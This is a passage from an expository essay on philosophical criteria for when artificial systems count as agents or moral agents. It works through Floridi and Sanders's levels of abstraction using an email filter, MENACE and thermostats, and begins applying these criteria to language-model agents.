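# When an artificial system counts as an agent or a moral agent: the criteria proposed before language models, and what they say of language-model agents

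## Agents, moral agents and the systems in question

An artificial agent is a human-made system, usually a computer program or a robot, that acts on its environment. In the early 1990s, computer scientists building programs that could sort mail or search a network with little supervision began to argue about what the term should cover. Philosophers also asked whether such a system can be a moral agent, an entity whose actions can be morally good or evil. Two answers have shaped the debate since. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, extended the class of moral agents to include programs that have no mental states. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, denied that a computer is or could be a moral agent, though she held that computers are part of the moral world. Both papers appeared well before language models, the text-predicting programs behind the software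 agents of 2025 and 2026, and their criteria are easier to understand when applied to a simpler program.

### One deleted message

Suppose Anna installs an email filter that learns. It keeps a score for every word, raising the scores of words in messages she deletes unread and lowering the scores of words in messages she answers. It deletes any new message whose total score is above a fixed limit. This works well for some months. Then an online pharmacy gets her address, Anna deletes forty of its advertisements unread, and the scores of words like "clinic" and "appointment" rise. The following week, her hospital emails her to move a scan to an earlier date. The filter deletes the message, and Anna misses the scan.

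There are at least four questions to ask about this, and people run them together all the time.

Anna was asleep when the message was deleted, and the programmer had never heard of the hospital, so neither of them deleted it. If an *agent* is simply a system that acts on its environment, the filter is one, since it changes what is in the mailbox. The rival definitions disagree about what more an agent needs.

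Anna is worse off because of what the filter did, so the filter was the source of a harm. One can accept this and still think the filter doesn't deserve blame, just as we wouldn't punish a toddler for letting the dog out. Floridi and Sanders use *accountability* to mean being the source of a good or evil action, whether or not the source deserves blame. In ordinary English, the word applies to people who have to answer for what they did.

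Blaming the filter makes sense only if it is *responsible*, meaning properly open to praise, blame, reward or punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility share three conditions. The person must be causally connected to the outcome and have some control over it, must know of the possible consequences and be able to weigh them, and must be free to choose. The filter more or less meets the causal condition. It plainly fails the knowledge condition, since a table of word scores contains nothing about scans or about what happens to people who miss them. The freedom condition is hard to apply because philosophers do not agree on what freedom requires, even in human beings.

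A *moral patient* is an entity that others can wrong or benefit. Anna is certainly one, but few people would think the filter is, or that she wrongs it by uninstalling it. A newborn baby is a moral patient but, on any traditional view, not yet a moral agent, so an entity can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders allow that artificial agents may be both.

Philosophers use the term *moral agent* in two senses, one for each of the two middle questions. In the looser sense, a moral agent is any entity whose actions can be good or evil. In the stricter sense, it must also be an entity that people can rightly praise or blame. Much of the disagreement over computers comes from this difference. Two philosophers may agree on every fact about Anna's filter and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

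### Why the question arose in the 1990s

Mainstream artificial intelligence paid little attention to agents until the mid to late 1980s (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995, *Intelligent agents*). *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) attributes this to researchers working separately on components such as learning, reasoning and vision, and expecting that these would be straightforward to combine. The typical product of the period was the expert system, such as MYCIN, which gave a person advice on bacterial infections based on information a user typed in. Because MYCIN received information about patients and affected them only through people, nobody had much reason to ask whether it had done something to a patient.

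Software agents acted without a human intermediary. Wooldridge and Jennings imagined an assistant that sorts its owner's mail by importance and, when a conference accepts the owner's paper, starts looking into travel without being asked. They did not claim that anything so sophisticated was imminent, but working prototypes of parts of it existed, and the consultancy Ovum predicted an industry worth some $3.5 billion by 2000.

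Some of these programs also learned, so their behaviour depended less directly on what their programmers wrote. No one wrote a rule telling Anna's filter to delete hospital mail; the filter learned it from her own habits and a pharmacy's advertising. Even a program that doesn't learn can surprise its author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, and saw it spread much faster than he had expected. Today, saying he did not foresee this would be a weak excuse, since everyone knows about worms. At the time, it was less obvious whether he was negligent if he truly had not foreseen it.

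When a large team contributes to an outcome, it is also difficult to settle who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. They also found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

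*Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001) puts this puzzle in older terms. Moral reasoning traditionally divides evil into moral evil, which human beings do (war, torture), and natural evil, which befalls them (earthquakes, famine). Autonomous programs on networks had begun to produce cases that fit neither category well. Anna's missed scan is a small example, because no person intended it or knew of it, yet it is hardly an act of nature.

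### Three definitions and a thermostat

It helps to define an agent before asking about moral agents, but computing researchers did not fully agree on a definition. Wooldridge and Jennings report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on artificial intelligence. Three definitions still became standard. A thermostat is a good test for them because it senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on and off, yet few people would intuitively call it an agent in an interesting sense.

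The most permissive definition comes from the field's standard textbook, by Russell and Norvig. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through actuators. (The first edition, of 1995, had "effectors" instead of "actuators".) Sensors and actuators need not be physical. A program can take keystrokes, file contents and network packets as sensory input, and it acts by writing to the screen, to files or to the network. A thermostat meets the definition, and *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig concede that a pocket calculator meets it too, since one could treat it as choosing to display 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", though this would do little to help anyone understand calculators. They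 accept this because they regard the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". On that view, the question about Anna's filter is whether it is useful to treat it as an agent, and there is no deeper fact about whether it is one.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, thought this definition too broad. They pointed out that if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output, every program is an agent. They defined an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, and that senses and acts on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails two of these conditions, because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again, and the cheques it prints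 do not normally alter its next input.

A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, which separates agents from ordinary programs by persistence and feedback. It runs continuously, and by turning on the heating it changes the temperature it will read ten minutes later. Franklin and Graesser foresaw this result and accepted it: "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." The requirement that an agent pursue "its own agenda" doesn't exclude thermostats, because goals that a designer has built in count as the system's own.

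The definition of Wooldridge and Jennings is the most demanding of the three, although they call it the "weak notion" of agency. It has four parts:

- *autonomy*: the system runs "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- *social ability*: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of agent-communication language;
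- *reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time;
- *pro-activeness*: besides responding, it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Three years later, Jennings and Wooldridge, writing with Sycara, concluded that neither a thermostat nor xbiff, a small Unix program that shows an icon when new mail arrives, is an agent. Both are situated in an environment and autonomous, they wrote, but neither is *flexible*, by which they meant responsive, pro-active and social together. A thermostat responds promptly enough, so it must lack initiative and sociability.

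Anna's filter meets the textbook definition and Franklin and Graesser's. The latter's feedback condition is relevant here because the filter deletes the hospital's messages, so Anna never sees them and can never correct the scores. Whether the filter meets the third definition is unclear. Jennings and colleagues themselves mention personalised email filters as typical applications of agents, yet it is hard to see what initiative the filter takes that xbiff does not, since both wait for mail to arrive. The obvious difference is that the filter learns, which the third definition does not require.

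Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion, common among researchers in artificial intelligence, on which an agent is a system that people conceive of or build in terms of belief, desire, intention and the like. This borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called a system *intentional* if one can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Almost anything passes that test taken alone. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. We gain nothing by doing so, because we already have a simpler, mechanical account of the switch. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description is in terms of beliefs and desires. That makes agency depend partly on how well the describer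 understands the machine, which some will find odd.

Writers use "autonomy" in incompatible senses. Jennings and colleagues consider a thermostat autonomous. Russell and Norvig would not, because they hold that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts, and a thermostat relies entirely on its designer. By their standard Anna's filter is fairly autonomous, since its scores come from her mail. Moral philosophers usually mean a person's capacity to act on thoughts and motives that are authentically his or her own. An argument that switches between these senses fails to establish its conclusion, and this mistake is easy to make in the literature on machine morality.

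### How a language-model agent works

In a current version of the example, Anna uses a language-model agent instead of the filter. She gives it access to her mailbox and asks it to clear out the junk.

The central component is a language model, a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Developers set the weights by *training* the network. They run it on an enormous quantity of text, compare its prediction of each next *token* (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. In later rounds they reinforce outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, such as code that passes its tests. The weights usually stay fixed after training.

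In *use*, the model takes in text of limited length, the *context window*, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, stress two consequences. The model is stateless, meaning it keeps no record from one exchange to the next, so anything that is to influence the output has to be in the context. And because sampling involves chance, the same request can lead to different outputs. Small changes in wording can also have large effects on the output.

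So far, the model only produces text. A fairly ordinary program around it, which engineers call the scaffold, turns it into an agent. With Anna's mailbox, the scaffold works roughly as follows.

1. The scaffold fills the context with standing instructions, Anna's request and a description of the available tools, for example one that lists messages, one that opens a message and one that deletes it.
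2. The model generates tokens. If they form a *tool call*, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and the message to use it on, the scaffold recognises it and pauses the model.
3. The scaffold carries out the call on the mail server and adds the result to the context, again as text.
4. The model runs on the longer context. It may produce a passage of reasoning, a call to open a doubtful message, or a call to delete one.
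5. The loop continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

Suppose the hospital's message is again deleted. The network only produced text, and ordinary code deleted the message. If anything here is the agent, the best candidate is the whole assembly of model, loop and tools, which is what the term *language-model agent* covers.

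Often the assembly also includes a memory, a file or database outside the model whose contents outlast the session. When Anna complains, the agent may save a note never to delete mail from the hospital, and the scaffold copies that note into the context at the next session. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, so if somebody erases the file, the mistake becomes as likely as it was before. Developers may later collect records of many sessions and train on them, but that is a separate process which people start, and it produces a new set of weights. Anna's old filter, though cruder, learned from use more directly, because every message she threw away altered the word scores that determined its behaviour.

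It is less clear what "the agent" refers to with a language-model agent than with a thermostat. Many agents can run on the same model at once, and only a page of notes may carry over from one session to the next. Perrier and Bennett conclude that language-model agents struggle to satisfy any of the usual criteria of agency, because to meet them an agent must be something that can be identified, and recognized as the same thing over time. They admit that this view is somewhat contrarian, since on the surface these systems amply meet the criteria.

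### The main positions

Views on moral agency divide further. Floridi and Sanders hold that a system can be a moral agent without free will or mental states if, at a stated level of description, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and its actions can do good or evil. Johnson replies that computer systems meet four of the five traditional conditions of moral agency but lack the intending to act that arises from freedom. Johnson still places them within the realm of morality because of the intentionality in them. Others think moral agency is not a yes-or-no question and sort machines into grades of it. A more traditional group holds that a moral agent must have consciousness, or real understanding, or free choice. Some focus more on a machine's makers than on its status. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue against Floridi and Sanders in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* that a program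 which runs on a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

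## Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability at a level of abstraction

A thermostat is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition but not under that of Jennings and colleagues, and further study of thermostats will not show which is right. Floridi and Sanders think that such disputes usually leave a parameter unspecified. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they make agenthood depend on which features of a thing one has chosen to observe. "The thermostat is an agent" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies those features, much as "the train is moving" is incomplete unless one specifies what it is moving relative to. Alan Turing treated intelligence similarly in 1950, when he first fixed a setting, a conversation by teleprinter, and then asked how well a machine would have to do in it.

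Floridi and Sanders call such a choice of features a *level of abstraction*. Their three criteria for being an agent apply only once somebody has chosen a level.

### Observables, levels and models

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, begin with the *typed variable*, which is a name together with the set of values it may take. An *observable* is a typed variable plus a statement of the feature it stands for. If one researcher records people's heights in feet and another records them in metres, both may write *h* and allow it the same rational numbers as values, but their observables differ because each person's height is a different number in each unit. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

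Choosing the set of values means deciding what matters. For a traffic light in Rome, {red, amber, green} may be enough. In Oxford the set needs a fourth value, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. Someone building the light would do better to record a wavelength.

Not every combination of values can occur. For example, the four lights at a crossing are never all green when they are working. A level of abstraction therefore needs a *behaviour*, a condition that picks out the combinations the system actually shows. For height in feet, the condition might be 0 < *h* < 9. Analysing a system at some level, for some purpose, produces a *model*.

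The usual illustration is an overheard conversation about an unnamed "it". A collector says that it has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage when not in use and has had a single owner. A tinkerer says that the engine is not the original one, that somebody has recently repainted the body and that the leather is very worn. An economist says that the old engine used too much fuel, that the market value is stable and that spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. The first speaker observes it as an owner would, the second as a mechanic and the third as an insurer, so they have different models of the same thing without any of them being mistaken.

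These three levels have no observables in common, so none is above another. A level can also contain others. A prospective buyer who observes everything that the owner and the mechanic observe is working at a *lower*, or more concrete, level than either of them, since the lower level has more observables.

### States and transitions

An agent acts, so a description of it must allow for change. The *state* of a system, at a given level, consists of the values of all the observables at one moment. A *transition system* is a non-empty set of states together with a family of transitions between them. A transition is *external* if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and *internal* otherwise.

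Whether a transition is internal depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose someone observes a car's speed but not the time, the position of the accelerator or the petrol consumption. At that level, acceleration to 60 miles per hour is an internal transition, a change with no input. If they also observe the accelerator's position, the same change is a response to the driver pressing the accelerator.

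A state may also have several possible successors, in which case the system is *nondeterministic* at that level. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with a game of chess. An observer who sees the board only along its files, the columns that run from one player to the other, knows which pieces stand on each file but not how far up. To this observer, a knight moves one or two files to the side, a rook that travels up its own file seems to stay where it is, and captures seem to happen by chance, so the game looks almost random. A second observer who sees only the ranks is no better off, but together the two can reconstruct the whole game. The apparent randomness comes from the observables each observer lacks, not from chess itself.

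### From an earthquake to the three criteria

Floridi and Sanders first try to define agents at a very high level of abstraction. *The Ethics of Information* (Floridi 2013) defines an agent at this level as a system situated in an environment that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on it over time. Both a person and an earthquake meet this definition, since an earthquake has large effects on its surroundings. Floridi accepts that nothing at this level separates the two, but he thinks an earthquake can hardly count as an agent, and he concludes that the level leaves too much out. He rejects the level because of this ordinary judgement about earthquakes rather than a general principle about levels.

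The second level adds observables for three properties. The book defines them as follows:

- *interactivity*: the agent and its environment can act upon each other;
- *autonomy*: the agent can change its state without direct response to interaction, by means of internal transitions, so it must have at least two states;
- *adaptability*: the agent's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

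The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which is nine years older, presents the criteria more loosely as "guidelines", and its wording differs in two important ways. It defines interactivity as responding to a stimulus by changing state, which covers only the environment's effect on the agent. It defines adaptability as the ability to change the transition rules, with no mention of what causes the change.

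Anna's email filter is interactive, because it receives messages and removes some of them. It also seems to be adaptable, because it learns from her deletions. Whether it is autonomous is less clear, because it does nothing until mail arrives.

Floridi illustrates the criteria by going through every combination of them at a single level of abstraction, namely what a video camera would record in about 30 seconds.

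| Criteria met | Floridi's example |
|---|---|
| none of the three | a rock |
| adaptability alone | no example given |
| autonomy alone | a pendulum |
| autonomy and adaptability | the solar system; a closed system |
| interactivity alone | a postbox; a mill |
| interactivity and adaptability | a thermostat |
| interactivity and autonomy | a juggernaut (a huge processional vehicle) |
| all three | a human being |

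Only the last row describes an agent. The rock counts as non-interactive only because the recording is brief. An observer who watched it erode over centuries would have to call it interactive.

The table doesn't quite fit the definitions. If adaptability means that interactions can change the rules, then a system that does not interact cannot be adaptable. The solar system should therefore not be in the fourth row, and the second row should be empty. Floridi does leave the second row empty, but on the weaker ground that such an entity is difficult to conceive at that level of abstraction. The 2004 wording avoids the problem because it does not require the change of rules to come from an interaction.

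The thermostat is a stranger case, because an ordinary thermostat always follows one rule, which is to turn the heating on when the temperature falls below a set point. Turning the heating on or off changes its state, but it is hard to see what in half a minute of video would count as a change of rule.

### A hospital thermostat and a coat of paint

Floridi and Sanders reach a different verdict on thermostats in another example, where they imagine a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the room's temperature. The observables are the device's inputs (the patients' data and the temperature), its state, and its output to the heater. At this level of abstraction, the thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable.

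Now suppose that one observes only the device's colour. The device is no longer interactive, since neither input nor output is in view. If its colour changes because of something unobserved in the surroundings, it becomes autonomous. If one then adds those surroundings to the observables, as input, the thermostat is interactive again and no longer autonomous. To become an agent, the device itself would have to change, not just the choice of observables. A future model, for instance, might have software that revises its own criteria of operation. It might learn that patients on one ward sleep badly above 20 degrees, and change its target accordingly.

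This is a thin sense of autonomy. A device that changes colour for no visible reason counts as autonomous until somebody finds the reason. Wooldridge and Jennings meant something different by the word, and what moral philosophers mean by it is further still from this sense.

SmartPaint is a real product, or at least was a laboratory one, and *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* cites a 2001 *New Scientist* report on it. It behaves like normal paint until vibrations that could lead to fractures appear in the structure underneath. Its electrical properties then change, and engineers can measure the change to learn that the structure needs maintenance.

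Someone who observes only the electrical properties over time sees them change without any input, so the paint appears autonomous, though neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer can also see the vibrations, Floridi and Sanders hold that the paint is an agent, because it receives data and adapts its state to them. If the observer also has a model of how the paint works, the electrical changes are seen to follow directly from the vibrations, and the paint is no longer an agent.

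The middle verdict seems too generous, because adaptability requires a change in the rules and the example doesn't mention one. A change of state in response to input is interactivity. An observer who doesn't know how the paint works could perhaps mistake interactivity for adaptability if, say, the same vibration produced a different reading in June than in January, but the paint would then count as an agent because of that mistake.

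A pendulum raises a similar problem. At a level that leaves out gravity and air resistance, according to Floridi and Sanders, a swinging pendulum appears only autonomous. It becomes adaptive if one adds air resistance, and interactive if one also observes the whistling sound it makes in the air. They do not combine these results, but gravity is still excluded, so the pendulum is still autonomous. It would then seem to meet all three criteria and count as an agent. Floridi maintains elsewhere that most things are not agents at any level, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. But if a pendulum qualifies, there may also be a level at which the strip does.

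### A machine made of matchboxes

The most careful of the examples is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of matchboxes and coloured beads, and it learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A human attendant operates it by following written instructions.

MENACE plays O and moves first. It has one matchbox for every position it may face on its turn. *The Ethics of Information* gives the number of these positions as 304, treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same position. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for squares on which to play. No box has beads for squares that are already full, so MENACE cannot make an illegal move.

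1. The attendant finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays O on the square it stands for.
2. The opponent plays X. The attendant goes to the box for the new position and draws again. MENACE makes at most five moves before the game ends.
3. If MENACE lost, the attendant removes the bead that it played from each box used in the game.
4. If the game was a draw, the attendant puts each of those beads back with one extra of the same colour.
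5. If MENACE won, each bead goes back with three extra.

Suppose the box for the empty board starts with twelve beads, four for each of the three openings (a corner, a side or the centre). MENACE then opens in the centre with probability 4/12, or 33%. If it does so and loses, the probability next time is 3/11, or 27%. After a draw it is 5/13, or 38%, and after a win 7/15, or 47%. The same adjustment is made in every box used during the game, and the moves that lead to defeat gradually disappear. According to Floridi, after enough games MENACE cannot make a losing move, and no one can play noughts and crosses better than that.

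Is MENACE an agent? Floridi considers three levels.

| Level | What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | the board at each turn and the outcome | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tournament | a long series of games and their results | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| System | the games, the boxes, the beads and the instructions | yes | yes | no | no |

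An observer who sees only a single game cannot tell that MENACE learns, because there is no other game to compare it with. Over a tournament, ordinary statistics show that its way of choosing moves is changing, so at this level it is adaptable and hence an agent. An observer who can also see inside the boxes finds that MENACE always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead from the box that matches the board. Only the number of beads differs from game to game, and the beads are part of the machine's state. Since the rule itself doesn't change, MENACE is not adaptable at this level and therefore not an agent.

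Floridi's conclusion that MENACE is autonomous deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. He bases it on the fact that the choice of move appears nondeterministic, but he defined autonomy by internal transitions, which involve neither input nor output. MENACE's opening move puts an O on the board, which is output, and it makes each later move only after the opponent has played. A fruit machine is just as unpredictable, and it does nothing until somebody pulls the lever. So either MENACE is not autonomous, or autonomy means only that the observed input does not determine what happens next. The second reading fits the examples better. It is also needed to count Anna's filter as autonomous, and Floridi and Sanders do count email filters as agents, provided the observer sees the mail going in and coming out but not the algorithm.

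They apply the same reasoning to software generally. Users of early programs could read the code, so a level of abstraction that included the code was appropriate. Most users of commercial programs cannot, and Floridi concludes that the appropriate level for such programs is the one that hides the code, at which a program that learns is an agent.

### Agents and open boxes

Suppose that Anna's brother, a programmer, reads the file of word scores. He now knows why the filter deleted the hospital's message and what it will do with the next one. At his level the filter follows a fixed rule, "add up the scores and compare the total with the limit", and is not an agent. At Anna's level it still is, though nothing in the filter changed when he opened the file. One could object that agenthood then only reflects the observer's ignorance, since a system stops being an agent for anyone who learns how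 it works. The chess example seems to support this objection. Someone who saw only the files of the board would be wrong to think that chess is a game of chance, and someone who sees only MENACE's results may be wrong in the same way to think that it changes its rule.

The objection is not quite accurate. Observers of a single game know less than observers of a tournament, and MENACE is not an agent for them. SmartPaint likewise became an agent when the vibrations were also observed. On this account, a system is an agent when the observer knows a good deal about what it does over time and little about how it does it. The objection can still be restated in terms of the observer's ignorance of how the system works.

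A better reply is that an observer can leave something out of a description while knowing about it. Floridi and Sanders quote the vision scientist David Marr on a bottle of gas. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature and pressure and leave out the individual particles, although they know the particles are there. Michie himself knew about the beads, but he could have watched a tournament and reported, at the tournament level, that his machine was adapting. On Floridi and Sanders's account, his report would have been true, because its truth depends on the chosen set of observables and not on what the observer knows about the rest. The argument from commercial software obscures this, because its reason for leaving out the code is that users have no access to it. By that argument, a company could turn its product from an agent into a mere program by publishing the source code.

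The comparison with gas also has a limit. A complete account of the particles helps explain the temperature without changing it, but opening the matchboxes overturns the earlier verdict, because the rule changes at one level of abstraction and not at the other.

Floridi also replies to critics who would trace an artefact's behaviour back to its designer. If being able to do so at some level of abstraction were enough to show that the artefact is no moral agent, he argues, then neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that there are no moral agents, human beings included. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a full description of the mechanism rules out machines alone. It is also awkward for Floridi, because given a complete enough description of a brain, a person's learning would be an update of state under fixed laws, and by the verdict on MENACE the person would not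 be an agent at that level either. He can accept this, because people remain agents at the levels at which we ordinarily deal with them. But then nothing is an agent without qualification, and whether something counts as one depends on which level we ought to use.

### Rules that are part of the state

After defining adaptability, Floridi adds that it may follow from interactivity and autonomy if an agent stores its transition rules as part of its internal state and those rules are visible at the level of abstraction in question. Such an agent can change its rules by changing its own state.

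This remark is difficult to reconcile with MENACE. The bead counts determine the probability of each move, so they are an excellent candidate for a stored rule. They are observable at the system level, where MENACE is interactive and autonomous, so by the remark it should have a good claim to being adaptive too. But it is judged not to be adaptive at that level, and Floridi draws from the case the general principle that a program is not adaptive if one observes its transition rule to be a consequence of its state. The word "may" in the remark leaves room for exceptions, but MENACE is an odd one, because it is the textbook example of a machine that learns.

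One might try to distinguish a rule from the numbers that it uses. On this view MENACE stores only numbers, and the remark is about systems that store whole rules and rewrite them. A little algebra shows why this doesn't help. Let *x* be the ordinary state of a system, *r* the rule it is currently following and *i* the input. Suppose that both the state and the rule change over time:

x(t+1) = f(r(t), x(t), i(t))

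r(t+1) = g(r(t), x(t), i(t))

For MENACE, *x* is the board, *r* is the contents of the boxes and *i* is what the opponent does. Now put the two together and call the pair *y* = (*x*, *r*). Then there is a single function *F*, built from *f* and *g*, such that

y(t+1) = F(y(t), i(t))

and *F* never changes. If chance plays a part, as it does with the beads, *F* gives probabilities instead of a definite result, but it is still fixed. The same can be done for any system whose rules change in a lawful way, including one that rewrites its own program from top to bottom. It follows that the MENACE verdict is quite general. At a level that shows the stored rules and how they change, *nothing* is adaptable, and the remark never applies.

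Alternatively, one can keep the remark and give up the verdict. MENACE is then adaptable even with its boxes open, because one can watch the games change the beads and the beads change the play. A system could then still count as an agent after its workings were inspected, which looks like an advantage. But one would need a way to tell which part of the state counts as a rule. Otherwise a combination lock would also be adaptable, since pressing 4 changes what pressing 7 will do, though nobody thinks the lock has learned anything.

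In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's view, which includes the table that controls the program. They classify tables as unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable by the program itself. A postbox would be at the bottom of this scale. MENACE, whose beads change with every game but whose instructions never do, presumably belongs in the middle. A designer who can see the code can still see these differences, so being able to see a program's code does not show that the program "is simply following rules and not adaptive".

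### Choosing a level

The verdict varies with the level, but Floridi and Sanders deny that people can therefore pick whichever level gives them the answer they want. They describe their position as pluralism without relativism. They argue that one can compare and rank levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how well the resulting models explain and predict. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi (2008) again defends levels as an epistemological method, a way of studying things, after criticism of the use of levels in philosophy.

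In the 2013 book, he gives more weight to purposes. Whether a level is right depends on what one wants it for. A child can reasonably treat his father's shoes as ships at the level of shape, but anyone who wants to sail to America needs a different level. This does not make what one finds at a level merely subjective. A chemist chooses to look at water's composition, but that choice does not make water H2O.

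This is enough to answer the charge that anything goes. To find out whether it also supports the verdicts about agents, we can apply the ranking to MENACE.

Requiring levels of abstraction to be coherent does not help to choose between them. Floridi and Sanders define coherence precisely for levels combined in a *gradient of abstraction*. They require that p₂ ⇒ P(p₁), where p₁ is the behaviour at a higher level, p₂ is the behaviour at a lower one, and P(p₁) is p₁ translated into the observables of the lower level. Whatever holds at the higher level must therefore still hold at the lower one. The tournament and system levels meet this condition, since the improvement in the results is exactly what one would predict from the beads. But the condition covers only the values of observables, not whether a system is classified as adaptable. MENACE can therefore count as an agent at one level and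 not at another, even when the two levels are coherent.

The system level makes better use of data and gives better predictions. Someone who can count the beads knows that MENACE will open in the centre with probability 7/15. Someone who has only the results must estimate this from past games, and the estimate will be out of date because the machine keeps changing. So the level at which MENACE is not an agent does better on two of the three standards. The same is true of Anna's filter, where her brother's level predicts better than hers.

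Floridi could answer that we may have a different purpose, such as learning what it is like to play against MENACE or to live with the filter, and that the beads and the scores distract from it. That is a fair answer, but Floridi and Sanders ultimately have a moral purpose, to identify sources of good and evil, and it isn't obvious that hiding the mechanism serves it. When a filter has deleted a hospital's message, anyone who wants to prevent a repeat will want to see the scores. Johnson goes further and argues that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to the moral question.

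In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) finds the examples particularly problematic, which is unsurprising given the solar system and the thermostat. He draws up a systematic table of how interactivity, autonomy and adaptability relate, to suggest where the account needs strengthening. His more fundamental objection is that there are no natural levels of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders do rely on such levels at times. They introduce MENACE as an agent at one level but not at another, equally natural one, and they write that systems which learn a user's voice are agents at natural levels. Lucas concludes that the level which adds the three criteria is too artificial and too simple to be a natural characterisation of morality.

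If levels are chosen to suit purposes, Floridi can drop the word "natural" and lose little of the method. He might say that every level is artificial, including the chemist's. The charge that the level is too simple is harder to answer, because nothing in the method explains why these three properties and not others are the right additions to the level of the earthquake. Floridi himself writes only that the right level is "probably" one that includes them, and he cites recent work that uses similar criteria. He replies to critics that the real issue is whether anyone can offer a better level, and that it is no use explaining agency by more obscure notions such as freedom or intentionality. This is a reasonable challenge, but it also means that the three criteria are a proposal to be judged by how well they classify cases, and the whistling pendulum counts against them.

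### The tentacle and the octopus

A recent objection concerns which system should be considered the agent. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacle meets all three criteria. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. When an octopus fetches an object, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it must bend to reach the object, without the brain. The tentacle responds to touch and to chemicals, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being severed. Yet Figà-Talamanca thinks it would be a mistake to call the tentacle an agent, because its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He draws the same conclusion about artificial systems, whose behaviour he would interpret in terms of the people who use them or the wider arrangements in which they operate.

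Figà-Talamanca takes the criteria to describe internal properties that a system has whether or not anybody interprets it as an agent. On that reading, opening MENACE's matchboxes could not change whether it counts as an agent, but the MENACE example requires that it can. His reading may well be the more sensible way to use the criteria, and it is close to what results from keeping Floridi's remark about stored rules, but it is not the account Floridi and Sanders gave.

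They would probably also accept that each of an octopus's eight tentacles could be an agent, because their view allows an agent to have agents as parts. They hold that a company can be an agent, since it interacts with its employees and other organisations, makes changes from within and revises its strategies. Its employees are agents too.

The tentacle does show that one must choose a system before choosing a level. A level is a set of observables *of a system*, and in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* the system is whatever one has decided to study. The brain's signals count as input from the environment if the system is the tentacle, but as internal transitions if it is the whole octopus. The three criteria can be applied to either, but they do not determine where the system ends.

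## Do language-model agents meet the criteria for being an agent?

Applying the three criteria requires first deciding what counts as part of the system. For the language-model agent that looks after Anna's mailbox, the system here is the model, scaffold and memory file together. Its environment is then Anna, the people who write to her and the mail server.

### The agent as a transition system

At any moment the state of the assembly is a pair (*c*, *m*), where *c* is the text in the context window and *m* is the content of the memory file. The weights, *w*, stay fixed while the agent works, and together with the scaffold's code they make up the transition rule. Most of what happens is a transition of one of these kinds:

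- the model draws a token *v* with probability p_w(v | c) and the scaffold adds it to the context, so (c, m) becomes (cv, m);
- the scaffold carries out a tool call and adds the result *r* to the context, so (c, m) becomes (cr, m);
- the scaffold saves a note *n* for later sessions, so (c, m) becomes (c, mn).

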